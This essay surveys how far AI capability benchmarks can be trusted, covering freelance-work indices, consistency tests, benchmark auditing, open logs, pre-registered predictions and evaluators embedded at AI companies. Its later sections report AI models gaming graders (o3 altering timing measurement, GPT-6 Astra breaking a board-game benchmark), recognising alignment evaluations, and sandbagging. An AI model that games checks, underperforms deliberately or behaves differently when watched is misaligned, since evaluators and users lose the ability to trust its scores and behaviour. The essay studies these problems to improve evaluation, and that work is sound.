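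Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first but found that work could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. So some scores on Epoch's rubric may have been too high, even though no model met all of its requirements.

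In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI deliverables poor in quality and 36% incomplete. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is weaker evidence of good judgement when evaluators reject nearly everything. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is evidence that the evaluators agreed most of the work was bad, but not that they would agree on which borderline work to accept. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work grew more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

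The best score was 4% in February, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and still below 5% in the middle of the year, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In November, Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

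Chance can't explain the rise or Fable's lead, since the 95% confidence interval for 41.3% of 230 projects runs from about 35% to 48%. Better scaffolds may explain part of the rise because, according to Brand and Burnham, the first tests gave agents only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. But the testers had fixed much of this before Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4%, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models.

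The jump also looks more sudden because nearly acceptable work earns no credit on the index. In 2025, evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, and newer models generally did better than older ones even though nearly all their work failed. A modest improvement can therefore make many projects acceptable at once, much as Willison described for coding agents the winter before.

These scores fit Mowshowitz's (2026) impression of Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* said the model would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Freelance projects that take days are closer to those tasks, and Fable completed about twice as many of them as Opus.

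### Why the same model gets such different scores

Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41% of the freelance projects and on none of Epoch's 11 tasks. The tasks and standards must differ, because a model with a 41% chance of success on each of the 11 tasks would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time. A freelance brief contains everything the project needs, while Epoch's research tasks also required judgement about what was worth studying. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

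Other tests of professional work disagree just as widely. Brand and Burnham compared three of them in February 2026:

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Average time for a person | Who judges the work | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | 7 hours | Experts compare it with human work | 74% (wins and ties) |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them | 2 hours | An AI model uses a rubric | 30% |
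| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers supplied past projects | 29 hours | Experts compare it with human work | 4% |

Models did worse on the two-hour tasks than on the seven-hour ones, so length alone doesn't explain the differences. APEX-Agents adds many irrelevant files to each task, and its makers used language models to make the tasks harder. The Remote Labor Index mostly asks for images, video and sound, which models handle less well than text. It also leaves out work that requires talking to a client or working on a team. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores on all three would mean that professionals delegate more and spend more time checking, not that AI could do their whole jobs.

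The choice of tasks can also change which model comes first. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the test, the best model scored only 12%. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although Fable 5.2 had clearly beaten it on Epoch's tasks. A company choosing between these two models would learn more from the test that resembles its own work than from an average of both tests.

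GDPx's makers were pleased that their first ranking matched their own impressions of the models. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but they also chose the tasks, so the ranking and their impressions could reflect the same preferences.

Testing every model on each employer's own work would be expensive. Judging one agent on the Remote Labor Index takes about 130 hours, because three evaluators each spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each of 230 projects. The evaluators spend only minutes on work that took a freelancer days, so they could miss faults that a client would find later. AI graders would be cheaper, but in Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work.

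### Right once and right every time

Someone who uses a model for real work also needs it to succeed consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures this with simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill, with small changes such as different names or a different layout. Each model answered every question six times.

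From these answers, the researchers calculated a model's chance of being right on a single try and its chance of being right on all of 16 tries, four for each question in a group. Suppose a model always answers three of the questions correctly but gets the fourth right in only five of its six answers. Its accuracy on a single try is 23 out of 24, or 96%. Its chance of getting all 16 right is one in three, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question leave out the wrong one.

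| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra led Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on a single try and by 29 points when every try had to be right.

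These figures help explain why a model with excellent scores can feel unreliable. Someone who asks 50 such questions a day would get about one wrong answer a day even from GPT-6.2 Astra, and about four from Opus 5.5. The mistakes are hard to predict. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. When one of the 12 best models had any failure in a group of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. So a model that answers a question correctly may still fail on a slightly different version of it.

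People also tend to misjudge which questions are hard for a model. Kelly and colleagues found that the categories easiest for people were often the hardest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always solved, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A user who sees a model miscount mugs may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it can't be trusted with a logic problem.

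The exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple things, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. People answered only the original question in each group, once and without calculators or other tools, rather than four versions four times each. They got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' accuracy.

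Consistency on simple questions is also different from doing a job well. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on the exam and Fable 5.2 came ninth, but Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra on Epoch's tasks. So Astra may feel more dependable to someone who asks many short questions, and Fable to someone who assigns a research project.

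## Ways to make a capability claim checkable

Suppose a company launches a model called M-7 as "a new generation of intelligence". No test result could show that this slogan is false, because it names no ability, test or rival. A checkable claim might read:

> The 3 September release of M-7 scores 12 percentage points higher than its predecessor, M-6, on the 400 tasks in version 2.1 of test T. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is 8 to 16 points. Both models made five attempts at each task in the same public scaffold, with a limit of $5 per attempt, and each score is the percentage of attempts that succeeded. An outside organisation ran the test and published the logs.

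Each detail prevents a misunderstanding that has arisen in practice:

| Detail | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|
| Exact model | Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with the Arena rating of a different version |
| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on FrontierMath Tier 4 before Epoch AI corrected the problems and 72.5% afterwards |
| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one scaffold and 98.6% in another |
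| Attempts and budget | OpenAI's 25% for o3 on FrontierMath probably required much more computing than Epoch AI's later test |
| Confidence interval | Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 amounted to four problems out of 41 |
| Logs | Yi-34B-Chat scored below chance on GPQA Diamond because it wrote its answers in the wrong format |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement within hours |

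Even a test's name can be ambiguous. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the firm's current tests and Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard among its old ones. Launch posts often omit such details. Marie (2026) writes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the scores companies published in early September would have made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie doubted this ranking because the companies had disclosed very little about their scaffolds, prompts and sampling.

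An outsider could try to refute the claim about M-7 by repeating the test. The interval of 8 to 16 points allows for the choice of tasks, but a repeat uses the same 400 tasks, so only randomness in the models' answers should change the result. If that randomness gives each measured lead a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, and a repeat should give a lead within about 3 points of the original 95% of the time. If the outsider measured a lead of only 7 points, then probably either one test went wrong or the two tests used different settings.

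The new claim covers much less than the slogan. It concerns one kind of task, and a 12-point gain may be ordinary for this company. To justify the words "new generation", the company would also need similar gains on other kinds of task and a larger improvement than it made between earlier models.

### Finding the faults in a test

A precise score is of little use if the test is poorly designed. To see how carefully researchers design benchmarks, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. Of these, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, 17.1% chose at least some tasks at random, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Where papers defined that ability, 47.8% of the definitions were contested.

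The review includes a checklist based on these findings. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it suggests that models answer with an expression such as 20 × 0.25 and the grader calculate the result, so that an arithmetic slip doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. Using the checklist mainly takes benchmark makers' time, but the review didn't test whether it produces better benchmarks. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, so the 16% figure covers research papers but not launch announcements. The percentages are approximate because a second expert checked only 46 of the papers, with moderate agreement.

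Existing benchmarks need repairs. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for faulty questions by analysing which models got which questions right. They assume that a single ability θ determines a model's results, so that its chance of answering a question of difficulty z correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

This is the curve behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, but with the same slope for every question. Since the chance of success rises with ability on every question, models that get one question right should also tend to do better on the others. If weaker models tend to get a question right and stronger ones tend to get it wrong, an expert should look at it. For one GSM8K question, the answer was 7 dollars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalised models for writing prices the way the question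 did.

Experts reviewed 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the flagging method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents 84% as the result for all nine. It also says that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the paper it describes gives about 5% as the share of invalid questions in one benchmark, GSM8K.

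The paper's most striking example also concerns only GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark's revision and second from the top afterwards. Good models score near 100% on this test, so a few wrongly marked answers can move a model many places. The grader seems to have been the main problem. When Truong and colleagues checked 100 of the questions separately, they judged about 30 invalid, and nearly all of those had grading faults.

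The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it needs answers from 60 to 80 models, preferably from at least ten organisations. Experts still have to review the results. It also can't detect a fault in a question that every model fails, because there is no pattern to analyse. It would therefore have been of little use for FrontierMath at its launch in November 2024, when none of the six models Epoch AI tried solved more than 2% of the problems.

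An AI model can check a benchmark for faults by reading its tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment tests. When the researchers removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, average scores rose by 9.9% and the models' ranking changed.

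One check of the method compared an audit of Terminal-Bench 2 with 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently. The auditor, in this case Opus 4.6, reported 24 faults. Of these, 14 were on the maintainers' list and 10 were not, though some of those 10 were real. The auditor missed the other 7 faults on the list. If the list were complete and the auditor made errors in the same proportions everywhere, the true share of faulty tasks would be about 25.7% × 21/24, or 22%. The total may therefore be roughly right, but a person still needs to check each verdict.

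Benchmarks need such audits even after careful human review. jonathanpgabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, notes that more than 1,000 experts and $500,000 in prizes went into Humanity's Last Exam, which still contained many wrong answers. The makers of Terminal-Bench 2 had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. The blogger had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tests for every task, then looked at the 15 with low ratings. Two were false alarms, three needed expertise the blogger lacked, and the other ten had real problems. In one, the model had to recover lost changes to a website, but another folder held copies of the finished files, which the tests would have accepted.

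The post proposes correcting benchmarks in small, frequent updates, as programmers do with software. A benchmark maintainer objected in the comments that a test is useful because it stays the same. After each change, someone has to rerun the old models, which is slow, and companies may have withdrawn some of them. Version numbers show readers which scores they can compare, but they don't remove the need for new runs.

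Few readers can audit a benchmark themselves, so Epoch AI publishes grades in its Benchmark Reviews, which it launched in October 2026. Later that month, it reported one new grade of "Verified" and three of "Flawed", and could not reach a verdict on four other benchmarks because it lacked information. Stanford HAI's policy brief *What Makes A Good AI Benchmark* (2024) was an early attempt at such grading. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, and most did best on design and worst on implementation.

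These grades make known faults easy to look up, but companies may ignore them, just as they kept citing Humanity's Last Exam after FutureHouse's report. Epoch AI also makes its own benchmarks, so it is grading competitors. It would help if other organisations reviewed Epoch's tests in the same way.

### Secret questions and open logs

People can find faults in a test more easily when its questions are public, but public questions also end up in training data, intentionally or not, as *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out. This is the main objection to fully open tests. Outsiders could inspect every task in SWE-bench Verified, and models learned some of the answers. Keeping questions secret makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath private, and many wrong answers went uncorrected for about a year and a half.

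A common compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest as a held-out test, as ARC Prize does. The sample shows what kind of problem the test contains, but not whether the hidden answers are correct. Bean and colleagues also recommend putting a canary string, a unique piece of text, in a benchmark's files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model has learned it. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

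Epoch AI makes a similar compromise with its logs. For most tests it runs itself, it publishes every exchange with the model, the grading of each answer and the number of tokens used, but visitors must first solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs that collect training data. For FrontierMath, it publishes logs for only ten public questions.

Logs can be used to check whether a model earned its score by doing the task as intended. The blogger jonathanpgabor recalls that METR asked o3 to make a program faster, and the model instead changed how the grader measured time. On GSO, another test of making code faster, more than half of o3's apparent solutions were tricks of this kind. If the logs are secret, readers have to trust that the tester looked for such behaviour.

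Test makers can also replace old questions regularly and publish the retired ones. This limits what models can memorise and eventually lets everyone check the answers, but scores are comparable only if the new questions are equally hard. Epoch AI had this difficulty when comparing models' results on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old and familiar to the models, with their results on its 2026 sequel. Epoch added the sequel to see how much that familiarity helped. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel.

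That doesn't mean Astra played the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games at that setting in the original and 95% in the sequel. The results suggest that Astra's skill didn't come only from knowledge of the old game, but the change in difficulty makes it hard to say how much that knowledge contributed.

### Predictions recorded before a release

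Public questions and logs don't prevent a company from running many tests and announcing only the best results. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and the company compares them on 20 independent tests. On each, the new model has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better by luck. The chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

If the company must name one test in advance and report the result whatever it is, the chance is 2.5%.

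A useful prediction would state the test, the settings and the expected score before the first run. A company that wants to keep its plans secret until launch could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the prediction. When the company later reveals the text, anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that the wording had not changed. This takes very little effort, but a company could run the test privately before "predicting" the result, so the method works best with a held-out test that someone else runs.

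In its first productivity trial, METR recorded developers' forecasts that AI would save them time. Without that record, some might have remembered being sceptical all along. Supporters of the competing explanations for Anthropic's recent progress could also record their predictions. Their explanations imply different gains on the company's index over the next year, so they could write down their figures now and specify which version of the index they mean.

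### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't test some claims, such as how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. One of Anthropic's stated criteria is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

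Using this kind of access takes a lot of staff time. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

An earlier METR review shows what access to private information can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would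 have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but only someone who had seen both versions could know how close the estimate was to 2.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's acceleration. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't judge that evidence themselves. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

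OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. Like Anthropic, OpenAI can redact confidential information, and it can also request delays. Even a short delay could matter for a claim about a new model, because most people read about a model in the days after its launch. If the four assessors' scopes overlap, one evaluator's mistake is less likely to go unnoticed. However, METR works with both companies, so the two arrangements are not fully independent.

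Access alone doesn't make a result repeatable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Anyone can rerun the computer check of a published Lean proof, but outsiders without METR's access can't repeat its analysis of Anthropic's internal data.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that outside auditors check every benchmark score in a launch announcement. The auditors would be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and companies would have no seats on their boards. Such auditors could have insisted that OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 table use the same settings for every model. They would add less on public tests such as GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI found no significant exaggeration. Companies would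 have to give the auditors time to test a model before its release, which could delay launches.

### Models that recognise a test

A newer difficulty is that models may notice they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports testing a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to break a rule. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

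The 96% is how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often this changed its behaviour. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real conversations, its behaviour in the evaluation might be fairly typical, but if it did so in only 1%, the evaluation would provide little evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't expect to be watched.

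The problem of models suspecting a test applies only partly to tests of capability. Suspicion can make a model act more honestly, but it won't give the model the ability to prove a theorem. A high score is therefore still good evidence of what a model can do, provided that it didn't know the answers or cheat. But models can cheat in unexpected ways. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break Epoch's board game benchmark. A model can find such tricks without suspecting a test, though knowing how graders work may make them easier to find.

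A low score is more ambiguous, because a model could fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests. This matters most for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because people could take a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release. In an ordinary product launch, the company wants a high score, so the more likely problem is a model that works harder on a test than on a customer's request.

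Testers could measure either effect by giving a model the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like an ordinary request from a colleague. If the model did equally well on both, recognising tests would probably not be distorting its capability scores much. The comparison would fail if the model recognised the ordinary-looking requests as tests. Testers would therefore also need to check its written reasoning for signs of this, though the reasoning may not show it.
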